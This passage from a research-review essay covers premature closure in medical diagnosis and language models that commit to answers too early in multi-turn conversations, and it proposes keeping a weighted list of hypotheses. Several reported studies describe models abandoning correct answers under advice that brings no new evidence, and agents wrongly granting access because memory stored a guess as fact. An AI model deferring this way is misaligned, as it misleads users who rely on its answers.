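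Premature closure probably explains only a small part of the harm, though. Distractors at the end led to almost as many matching errors as early ones, even though they came too late to cut the reading short. Accuracy did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two positions. Students were also instructed to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and remember that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged haste.

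### A wrong diagnosis from another doctor

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis that someone else has already made. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a wrong diagnosis. They used a mannequin that breathes and has a pulse to simulate a man having a heart attack, and a doctor in another room provided his voice. When participants asked why he had come, he reported his family doctor's opinion, which differed between randomly assigned groups. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes with him, and the others had four.

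| What the family doctor suspected | Students who were right | Physicians who were right |
|---|---|---|
| An unspecified emergency | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| A heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | not tested |
| A pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

A family doctor's opinion is evidence, so participants reasonably gave it some weight, but they did little to check it. Students who heard the wrong diagnosis typically asked one question specific to an embolism, and they asked no more questions in total than the control group despite the extra minute. In the end, 31 of these 52 students and 6 of the 23 physicians gave embolism as their own diagnosis.

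Among physicians, a routine test limited the effect of hearing the wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 who heard it, 21 either identified the heart attack or ordered a full ECG, which would probably have revealed it. Only 28 of the 52 students did either.

Meyer and colleagues stopped the physician trial early because the difference was already clear. Stopping at that point tends to exaggerate an effect, so the true drop among physicians may be smaller than 30 points. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* reports that misleading framing in a handover did not affect how quickly doctors reached the right diagnosis in a simulated anaesthetic emergency. But only a third of them resolved the case correctly, so the case may have been too hard to reveal an effect.

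### Teaching about biases, and checklists

One remedy is to teach doctors about premature closure and other biases so they can notice them in their own thinking. Few good trials have tested this. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 papers, only five of them about cognitive bias, and a single randomised trial. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment in which students taught about biases did better than a control group on five cases. But the experiment was not fully randomised, and its designers built common biases into the cases, so it may not predict performance with ordinary patients.

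Checklists can prompt doctors to stop and question a diagnosis at a set point. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested one called SLOW. Its users consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. On ten cases designed to trigger biases, doctors and students who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 right, compared with 3.1 for a control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.9 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.5 more.

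In separate interviews, users thought SLOW had improved their reasoning. The doctors and students who tried TWED also found it useful, but Chew and colleagues did not measure whether it made them more accurate. The SLOW trial is a reason not to rely on such impressions, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit, because three quarters of the 300 recruits gave incomplete or unusable answers. The checklist also didn't slow people down significantly, so some may have clicked through it without thinking.

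### Deliberate reflection

In deliberate reflection, doctors examine the evidence in the case instead of their own thinking in general. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure.

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings it should have produced but that are absent.
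3. Name alternative diagnoses and make the same lists for each.
4. Rank the diagnoses and choose one.

For the man with cirrhosis, the old operation would support the hypothesis that his cancer had returned. But cancer would not readily explain the spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, which are typical of liver disease. The lists contain much the same information as Heuer's matrix, but the doctor works through one hypothesis at a time instead of one item of evidence at a time.

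Reflection has the best evidence of these remedies. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, combined the trials of guided reflection and found an improvement of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They considered studies of the other remedies too flawed to combine. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, reviewed 29 studies of a wider range of tools, with 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, they found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

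If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these effects amount to roughly 10 and 5 extra correct diagnoses per 100 cases. Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups, so their analysis does not show which tools work best or for whom.

*From Classroom to Clinic* describes a trial in which 79 trainee doctors diagnosed written cases that came with a diagnosis suggested by a referring doctor. Reflection reduced the rate at which they accepted misleading suggestions from 25.9% to 17.6%. It also raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the suggestion was correct, so it did not simply make them distrust other doctors.

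### Naming alternatives

Reflection takes time, and clinicians spend much of it thinking of other diagnoses. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested how many alternatives are worth asking for. They randomly assigned 186 students to give their first impression of four cases, or to complete a reflection table with two or six alternatives.

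| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |

The longer lists often contained the right answer, but students did not choose it more often. They changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and abandoned a correct one 40 times. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, so the trial found no benefit and no clear harm. Asking for six alternatives barely improved on asking for two, partly because students could think of only about three.

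Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason analytically and may therefore gain less from reflection than experienced doctors. The result also shows that coverage, the share of correct answers a list contains, can improve when the final choice does not, so an assistant that lists good alternatives still needs a reliable way to weigh them.

*Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* reports students' scores across 12,400 online cases. Scores for building a differential (the list of possible diagnoses) were 12% higher in the cases students diagnosed correctly than in the ones they got wrong, and scores for ordering tests were 51% higher. These are only associations, but they suggest that gathering the right evidence may matter more than lengthening the list.

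### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why distractors and wrong referrals mislead people. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than missing knowledge. He considers the research on bias training mixed but says it tends to show a benefit. If the fault is in how doctors think, a procedure might correct it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that different biases need different procedures. A doctor stuck on a first impression may need to name several hypotheses at the start, while one who interprets new facts to fit a favourite diagnosis may need to look for evidence against it.

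Norman replies that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces errors. He regards premature closure as a convenient label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis, not as the cause of the error. He also points out that a distractor is real clinical information. A program applying Bayes' rule would also move towards the diagnosis it suggests, which Norman confirmed by asking an AI to simulate such an analysis of the cirrhosis case.

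This argument shows that some shift towards the distractor is rational, but not that students shifted by the right amount. It also doesn't explain why an early distractor made them read faster. Norman acknowledges that his program would give the same answer wherever the distractor appeared, but notes that the distractor's position had only a small effect on students' diagnoses.

Al Essa and colleagues agree with Norman that knowledge matters most, even though their experiment is about premature closure. They cite their own earlier studies, in which biasing information had no effect on physicians who knew enough about the diseases, especially the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. A student who has never learned these findings cannot use them to counter the distractor, and may appear to have settled on a diagnosis too soon when in fact no other diagnosis came to mind.

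The simulator trial is harder to explain in this way. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who recovered from it scored no higher on a written test of knowledge than those who did not. Many knew that the quality and spread of the pain are typical signs of a heart attack, but those who did were no more likely to ask about either. However, the test did not cover how to tell a heart attack from an embolism, the kind of knowledge Al Essa and colleagues consider protective. Physicians presumably had more of it, and the wrong diagnosis lowered their accuracy by 30 points, compared with 65 for students. But 8 of the 23 physicians still missed a common emergency, so knowledge seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

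The trials of reflection support a position between the two. Reflection supplies no new medical facts, so when it helps, people must already have known something they did not use in their first answer. It cannot help someone who does not know which findings matter.

### What each side predicts for a model

A language model with wide medical knowledge can help separate the two explanations. If missing knowledge is the main cause, a model that can state which findings distinguish two diseases should also use those findings when diagnosing. A distractor would change its probabilities by the same amount wherever it appeared. Most of the model's errors would involve diseases where its knowledge is weak, and teaching it about biases or making it list alternatives would help little.

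If bias is the main cause, the same model would still favour a diagnosis that came up early, perhaps because its first guess influences the text it writes next. Making it check the findings for and against each diagnosis would then recover some accuracy without adding medical knowledge.

A tester could first ask the model how to distinguish the two diseases, then give it the same case with the distractor at the beginning, at the end and left out. If the model knew the distinguishing findings but its diagnosis depended on the distractor's position, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation. If the distractor shifted the diagnosis equally in both positions, that would not be enough to show bias, because the distractor is evidence and should have some effect. Lin and colleagues found that order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their tasks involved ambiguous requests rather than diagnosis.

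## Find where an assistant commits too early

Researchers find out when an assistant settled on a wrong answer by giving it a problem with a known answer, one piece at a time. After each piece, they record whether the assistant has answered, whether the answer is right and whether it has changed. The final answer alone does not show this, because the assistant may have settled on it in its first reply or its last.

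### Splitting a problem into pieces

Laban and Hayashi established the design of these tests in 2025. In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the other facts in separate messages. If the user mentions the melting last, an assistant that answers one message too soon will say three hours instead of five.

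Each model received the original problem, the problem split into a list of pieces in one message, and the same pieces spread over several messages. The list was included to check that splitting the problem did not lose information. Across six tasks, the list lowered scores by about 5%, while spreading the pieces over several messages lowered them by 39% and made every model do worse on every task. In a smaller test with two models, scores dropped even when a problem was split into just two messages.

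Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each problem ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A developer who tries each conversation once could easily miss the problem.

These conversations ended as soon as the assistant gave a right answer, so they could not show whether it would have abandoned that answer later. They also did not show when an answer was premature, which depends on the evidence available, not the number of messages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) addresses this by labelling 1,661 points in 423 conversations according to whether the user has supplied everything the task needs. In some conversations the user does so early, so a model cannot do well just by waiting for the end.

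### Medical cases with the question first or last

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tracked 11 models' answers to the end of each medical case. Their benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing collections. A language model split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, symptoms, examination and laboratory results, giving about nine turns per case.

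In one version, the model saw the question and the possible answers first and was told to wait until it had enough information. After each piece of evidence, it could wait, answer or change its answer. In the other version, the model saw the question only after all the evidence. The table gives results for two models on MedQA, the largest of the five collections at 600 cases.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
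|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the whole case at once | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Question first: accuracy of the first answer | 76.5% | 87.7% |
| Question first: accuracy of the final answer | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Question last: accuracy | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Question first: cases with no answer at all | 0.8% | 21.7% |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to the complete case. Claude's were only 6 points less accurate, but it left more than a fifth of the cases unanswered, even after seeing all the evidence. Its accuracy figures for the question-first version exclude those cases. If they are included, Claude ended with the right diagnosis in about 73% of cases and GPT-5-mini in about 94%. A tester who looked only at the accuracy of first answers would reward Claude's caution without noticing that it led to fewer correct diagnoses.

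Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, but this figure accompanies a chart of GPT-5-mini alone, and the models varied widely. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered after 3.7 turns on average and Claude after 6.5. Med42-70B, a medical model, almost always answered from the question and options alone, before it had learned anything about the patient. Training that rewards guessing may contribute to this, but the benchmark did not test it.

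Models that waited longer generally lost less accuracy at their first answer. Selection may explain part of this, because some of these models left many cases unanswered. MedGemma-27B waited longest, 7.2 turns on average, and gave no answer in 47% of the nine-turn cases. If those were mostly hard cases, skipping them would have raised its measured accuracy.

### When someone acts on the first answer

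GPT-5-mini usually corrected its early mistakes. In every 1,000 MedQA cases, its first answer was wrong in 235. By the end, it had corrected 200 of those and changed 17 of the 765 right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of almost 12 good revisions to every bad one. Claude's ratio was about 10 to 1, and Fang and colleagues report a headline figure of 10.6 to 1 for commercial models.

They call this self-correction, but the models were also receiving new evidence, which should move answers towards the truth. Even so, some small models did not benefit. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned right answers in 16.0% of cases and corrected wrong ones in only 9.6%.

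The harm from an early answer therefore depends heavily on when someone acts on it. A clinician who started treatment on GPT-5-mini's first answer would act on a wrong diagnosis in 235 of the 1,000 cases. One who waited for the final answer would do so in 52, slightly more than the 45 expected if the model had seen the whole case at once. When an assistant can send emails or delete files, its first answer may itself be an action, so the user may have no chance to wait.

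A model that answers too early does not always recover by its final answer. Med42-70B scored 86.3% when given whole MedQA cases, but its final answers scored only 68.3% when the question came first. Putting the question last, which gave the model no chance to answer early, raised the score to 79.0% and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In Laban and Hayashi's tests, even strong models did much worse by the end of the conversation. The type of answer may explain some of the difference from MINT. A model can replace option B with option D without keeping anything of B, but a program or database query may have early assumptions built into many lines. In four of their tasks, the last attempts in split conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the programs that worked were 27% longer, which suggests models were patching old drafts and leaving traces of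 the earlier interpretation.

### The pull of laboratory results

Some evidence is more likely than other evidence to prompt an answer. Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to different turns in ten-turn cases and recorded how often GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after seeing them. The counts below are the smallest that fit their published percentages.

| Results arrive at | All cases | Diseases that depend on laboratory tests | Other diseases |
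|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 27 of 36 (75%) | 22 of 25 (88%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Turn 5 | 5 of 36 (14%) | 4 of 25 (16%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Turn 10 | 3 of 36 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Part of this decline is automatic, because a model can give its first answer only once and has usually done so by turn 10. But the large number of answers at turn 2 suggests that laboratory results prompt the model to commit, much as a salient detail can lead medical students to settle on a diagnosis.

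Committing at that point can be reasonable, since a blood test may settle the diagnosis. Across all the MedQA cases with laboratory results, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Early results seem to have led it to answer sooner without making its answers less accurate overall.

Fang and colleagues argue that early results do more damage when diagnosing the disease depends less on laboratory tests. The individual specialties have too few cases, and the pattern across them is too mixed, to settle this. In dermatology, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 6 of 11 cases with early results and 10 of 11 with late ones, but in obstetrics and gynaecology it was right in 15 of 23 with early results and 11 of 23 with late ones.

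Fang and colleagues also advise holding back laboratory results to prevent a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3 points. But that figure matches the benefit they found from delaying the question. With laboratory results late in both versions, Claude scored 92.4% when the question came last and 69.1% on its first answer when the question came first. Delaying the question is rarely practical with a real user, and Fang and colleagues describe it as a way of analysing models, not a realistic procedure for using them.

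### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated its tests on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared old and new models on the same six kinds of task. When the instructions came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's score on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it performs in a conversation.

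Losses were smaller when models answered factual questions with the help of retrieved documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models and found an average loss of 5.1 points, measured by how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run. Handa and Azad scored each conversation by its best answer, so a model lost no points for dropping a good answer later.

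GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in the tests by Li and colleagues but only 5.4 in those by Handa and Azad. The size of the problem evidently depends on the task and the scoring, so a developer needs to measure it on the conversations an assistant will have.

### The model's own earlier answers

The loss may occur because a model's own earlier answers bias its later ones. But the first evidence could also anchor the model before it gives any answer, or the model could lose track of details scattered over many messages. All three would lower the final score, so separating them requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

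The cleanest test of the first explanation comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it another model's answer, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The other model was fictitious, and in some conditions they withheld its answer. They sometimes let Gemma see its own first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

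Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, though that answer contained no new evidence. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Gemma was therefore favouring its own answer, not just any answer in the text.

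Simple copying does not explain this. The researchers also gave Gemma an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and planted a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview. All these models are now old, and choosing between two latitudes is much simpler than most conversations.

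Li and colleagues tested longer conversations by replacing every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks marked only right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers and turned 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Some of these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the 18.6 points the models had lost on average. In a smaller test, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the original length worked equally well, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

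The average effect was small, but it varied widely by task and model. Replacing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 13 points on programming, where earlier replies may contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its replies. Deleting an assistant's history is therefore useful as a test, but it doesn't work well as a general fix.

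Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time to find out which replies were responsible. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates how often a single reply was to blame, because each conversation had several replacements and any of them could have helped by chance. Early replies were only slightly more harmful than later ones, so the first answer is not necessarily the one to fix.

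*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* looked for similar effects in real conversations. GPT-5.2 carried over mistakes or unwanted features from its earlier replies in 14.3% of turns, as judged by another model. In one example, a user asked to replace one plotting method with another, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 problems they retested disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was partly guaranteed, because a model cannot carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed.

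### First evidence and scattered details

MINT can help separate anchoring on evidence from anchoring on an answer. Fang and colleagues varied the position of the laboratory results while keeping the question last, so the models had no earlier diagnosis to anchor on. GPT-5-mini scored 96.3%, 95.9% and 95.6% with early, middle and late results, and Claude scored 93.5%, 90.2% and 92.4%. Order made little difference, which counts against strong anchoring on the earliest evidence. But the laboratory results were accurate, and the models saw everything before answering. A harder test would put a misleading detail first and still withhold the question until the end.

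There is better evidence that models lose track of details scattered across a conversation. Laban and Hayashi added a final message that restated every piece of the problem, which raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. The extra attempt may account for some of that 17.5-point gain. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the same restatement with no conversation before it. The remaining gap of 14.3 points appears to come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

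Models are especially likely to neglect details from the middle of a conversation. In Laban and Hayashi's summarising task, the user supplied new documents in each message. By the eighth message, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

The information is often still available to the model. Handa and Azad compared conversations with single questions in cases where the system had retrieved every document it needed. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, so missing documents could not explain the difference. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined the internal activity of eight open models after a user had changed a detail of a request. They could identify both the old and the new detail from this activity with about 87% to 94% accuracy, and both still influenced what the models did. The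 models retained the correction but did not reliably use it in place of the old detail.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. This explanation fits vague requests better than it fits MINT, where the model had the question, the options and an instruction to wait. Misreading the user is unlikely to be the main reason for early answers there.

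### Giving up a correct answer

An assistant can also change its mind too easily. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the answer were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The assistant should keep its answer but with less confidence.

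Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would. In the example, that shift would take the assistant from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about as far as Bayes' rule would.

When the adviser was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma still switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential. They add that flattery alone would not explain the whole pattern, since a flattering model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it.

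The advice in this experiment came from a supposed second model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond to users who push back. Fang and colleagues cite a closer case, a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues in which models in medical conversations abandoned correct early assessments in favour of later suggestions. GPT-5-mini rarely dropped a right answer in MINT, but that reveals little about how it handles pressure, because each later message brought real evidence about the patient and nobody simply insisted that the answer was wrong.

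A tester needs to compare how often an assistant changes its answer after new evidence with how often it does so after objections that contain no evidence. If the rates are the same, the assistant is responding to the disagreement rather than the evidence.

Reducing one of these failures can make the other worse. When nobody gave advice, hiding Gemma's first answer removed its overconfidence almost entirely. But Gemma's attachment to that answer had also partly protected it from bad advice. When the advice opposed its answer, hiding the answer raised the rate of switching from 39% to 85%. Gemma's confidence in its original answer was then 30 points too low on average, compared with 9 points too high when it could see the answer.

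## Keep a list of live hypotheses across a conversation

An assistant may cling to its earlier answer if it can see it, and may give up a good answer too easily if it can't. A record of the hypotheses and evidence, kept separate from any answer, could help with both problems. The assistant can then discard a draft without losing the reasons behind it, and check an objection against the evidence rather than against its own earlier words.

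### What the record contains

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop fails for some customers, and the owner asks an assistant to find out why. The record would contain:

- The hypotheses, each with a weight. Here they are a recent software release, the payment provider and the database.
- The residual hypothesis, "something else".
- The evidence for and against each hypothesis, with its source and an estimate of how probable it is under each one. This is the ACH matrix with probabilities instead of plus and minus signs.
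- The assumptions behind the evidence, each with a status: tentative, confirmed or contradicted. "The failures began before the release" is tentative while it rests on the owner's memory, and confirmed once the server logs show it.

The list should record the evidence behind each weight, because an assistant that stores only "payment provider, 52%" cannot correct the figure if one of the facts behind it turns out to be wrong. It should also record the status of each entry. Otherwise, "the memo is for the board" reads the same whether the user said so or the assistant guessed.

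Each hypothesis should describe a complete situation. *LAMB* (2026), which keeps several hypotheses in a model's internal state, gives the example of a mug that is equally likely to be in the cabinet or the sink. If a system stores these locations as two independent facts, each 50% likely, that implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Storing them as two rival hypotheses, one for each place, rules out both impossible cases.

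Some evidence suggests that recording possibilities as well as facts helps more than recording facts alone. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gave some agents in simulated household and science tasks a memory of what they had already seen. Agents that also received probabilities for where unseen objects might be did consistently better.

### Working through the checkout problem

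The numbers below are illustrative. The second column gives the probability, under each hypothesis, that the owner would report that the failures began before the release.

| | Start | Probability of the report | After the report | Fraud filter added | After the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent release | .50 | .05 | .10 | .10 | .86 |
| Payment provider | .25 | .50 | .52 | .50 | .07 |
| Database | .15 | .40 | .25 | .24 | .04 |
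| Fraud filter | – | .50 | – | .10 | .01 |
| Something else | .10 | .30 | .13 | .06 | .01 |

The assistant first proposes hypotheses and gives each a starting weight. The release gets .50 because new faults often come from recent changes.

To update the weights, the assistant multiplies each one by the probability of the report if that hypothesis is true. This gives .025, .125, .06 and .03, which add up to .24. Dividing each by .24 gives the third column. The payment provider now has the highest weight, and the release has fallen to .10.

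The probability of the report under the release hypothesis is low but not zero, because the owner may have the date wrong. A zero would rule out the hypothesis permanently, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. The .30 for "something else" is harder to justify, because nobody knows how likely the report would be under an unnamed cause. A middling value at least makes "something else" useful as a warning. If the report had been only 5% likely under each of the three named causes, the probability of "something else" would have risen from .10 to .40, a strong hint to look for a new hypothesis.

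The assistant removes a hypothesis from the live list when the evidence has nearly ruled it out. It should archive the entry with the evidence against it, in case that evidence later turns out to be wrong. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) uses the word "tombstone" for a similar marker on an instruction that the user has withdrawn. At .10, the release is still likely enough to stay on the live list.

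Next, the owner mentions that the shop tightened its fraud filter last month. The assistant adds this as a hypothesis and gives it a starting weight of .05, taken from the residual's .10. It then scores the new hypothesis against the evidence already on record, as the fourth column shows, which it could not do properly if it had stored only the latest weights.

Finally, the server logs show that the first failure came two hours after the release. The owner had misremembered, so the assistant marks the earlier report as contradicted and takes it out of the calculation. Suppose the timing in the logs is 60% likely if the release is to blame and 10% likely otherwise. Starting again from the original weights, the release rises to .86. (The last column adds up to .99 because of rounding.)

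If the assistant had added the logs as new evidence but kept counting the mistaken report, the probability of the release hypothesis would have reached only .40. When evidence is corrected, the assistant has to remove the effect of the old evidence as well as add the new.

The assistant should then rebuild its answer from the record and explain how to reverse the release. If it had already drafted an email asking the payment provider to investigate, adding a paragraph about the release would leave the owner with a confused email to the wrong company.

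### What remains after a correction

Lin and colleagues at Meta tested how well models rebuild an answer after a later message clarifies an ambiguous request. Their main set had 290 such tasks in writing, planning and coding. They ran two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored each final answer for contamination, meaning traces of the abandoned interpretation in its wording, content or structure.

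Putting the ambiguous request first, which lowered Pro's success, hurt Flash even more.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the full request at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Success with the clarified request first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Success with the ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro satisfied about 74% of the explicit constraints in all three versions, but it evidently missed what the user wanted overall more often.

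The type of task made a large difference. The last two rows below come from a separate experiment on whether models that acknowledge a correction also act on it.

| | Writing | Planning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the ambiguous request first | 69.3% | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Average contamination (0 means no traces) | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.256 |
| Acknowledged the correction | 84.0% | 96.4% | 93.5% |
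| Revised the answer | 94.3% | 93.3% | 86.4% |

The low success rate in coding may only mean that those tasks were harder. The contamination score, which is more informative, was about twice as high for code as for writing. This fits the earlier evidence that models patch old programs instead of rewriting them. The models also acknowledged corrections more often than they acted on them in coding, while in writing they often revised the text without mentioning the correction.

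Lin and colleagues then told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The success rates are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40. If those were the counts, the increase could easily be due to chance.

In their small comparison of ways to respond, contamination scores were 1.20 for answering directly, 0.82 for listing assumptions first, 0.40 for asking first, and zero for the two-phase policy of asking and then regenerating the answer. Listing assumptions still led to a wrong commitment in 27.3% of runs, which fits 3 runs out of 11. The ranking is plausible, but the test was too small to show how much each policy helps.

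In a further test, an instruction to ask when uncertain raised the rate of clarifying questions from 15% to 100% and reduced wrong commitments from 42.5% to zero. But all the requests were ambiguous, so the test could not show whether the instruction would also lead to needless questions about clear requests.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models from one family, on controlled tasks. Contamination is hard to measure, especially in the structure of code. They regard the rollback and two-phase tests as checks on the mechanism, not as a general solution. They only sketch the full record of hypotheses.

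### Summaries that erase uncertainty

Long conversations take a lot of compute to process, so many assistants replace older messages with a summary. When Lin and colleagues examined summaries of ambiguous conversations, 62.5% presented the ambiguity as settled. Only 5% contained the wrong interpretation, so the most common error was leaving out the uncertainty. Replacing the full history with a summary raised task success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228, which a developer who measured only task success would miss.

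An assistant that sees only the summary cannot recover what the summary left out. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formal reason. The summary comes from the history alone, so it cannot contain more information about the true situation than the history does.

An assistant that stores a guess as a fact can also miss the chance to discover its mistake. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees an online service time out several times and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never learns that the cause was a temporary limit on requests. The paper's system instead stores both explanations with their probabilities and shows them to the agent. It had the best average results of the memory systems tested on two benchmarks.

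However, their update rule differs from Bayes' rule. When evidence of strength *s* supports a conclusion with probability *p*, the new probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). A conclusion at 50% rises to 75% after one supporting observation of strength 50%, and to about 88% after another. If both observations are timeouts from the same outage, the rule counts one fact twice. The stored probabilities also don't have to add up to 100%, so they work better as rough measures of support than as the weights in a differential list.

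Commercial memory products can record a guess as a fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted a tentative remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator. The products mem0 and LangMem stored it as a confident statement in all ten tests. Acting as an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of access requests when Alice was described in its memory as an administrator, and none when she was described as "probably" one. GPT-4o-mini still granted 40% with "probably".

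Adding an "unverified" label to a confident statement was less reliable. In a similar task, the label reduced Claude's wrongful grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini. Telling agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrongful grants, but it also made them refuse to decide even when the memory was correct. They decided correctly when they could check a second source, a staff directory that was always right, though a real one may not be.

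The format of a stored note also affects whether its uncertainty survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields for the claim, source, certainty and date. A model then compressed eight notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed notes longer did not help.

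Labels are therefore worth using, but even with them Haiku lost the doubt more than two thirds of the time. A safer design keeps the record of hypotheses out of the summary and retains the original messages, so the assistant can recalculate when something changes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports keeping the originals. Agents working on a stream of puzzles did better when they could choose to retain past episodes than when the system forced them to merge those episodes into general lessons.

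### Why listing hypotheses can backfire

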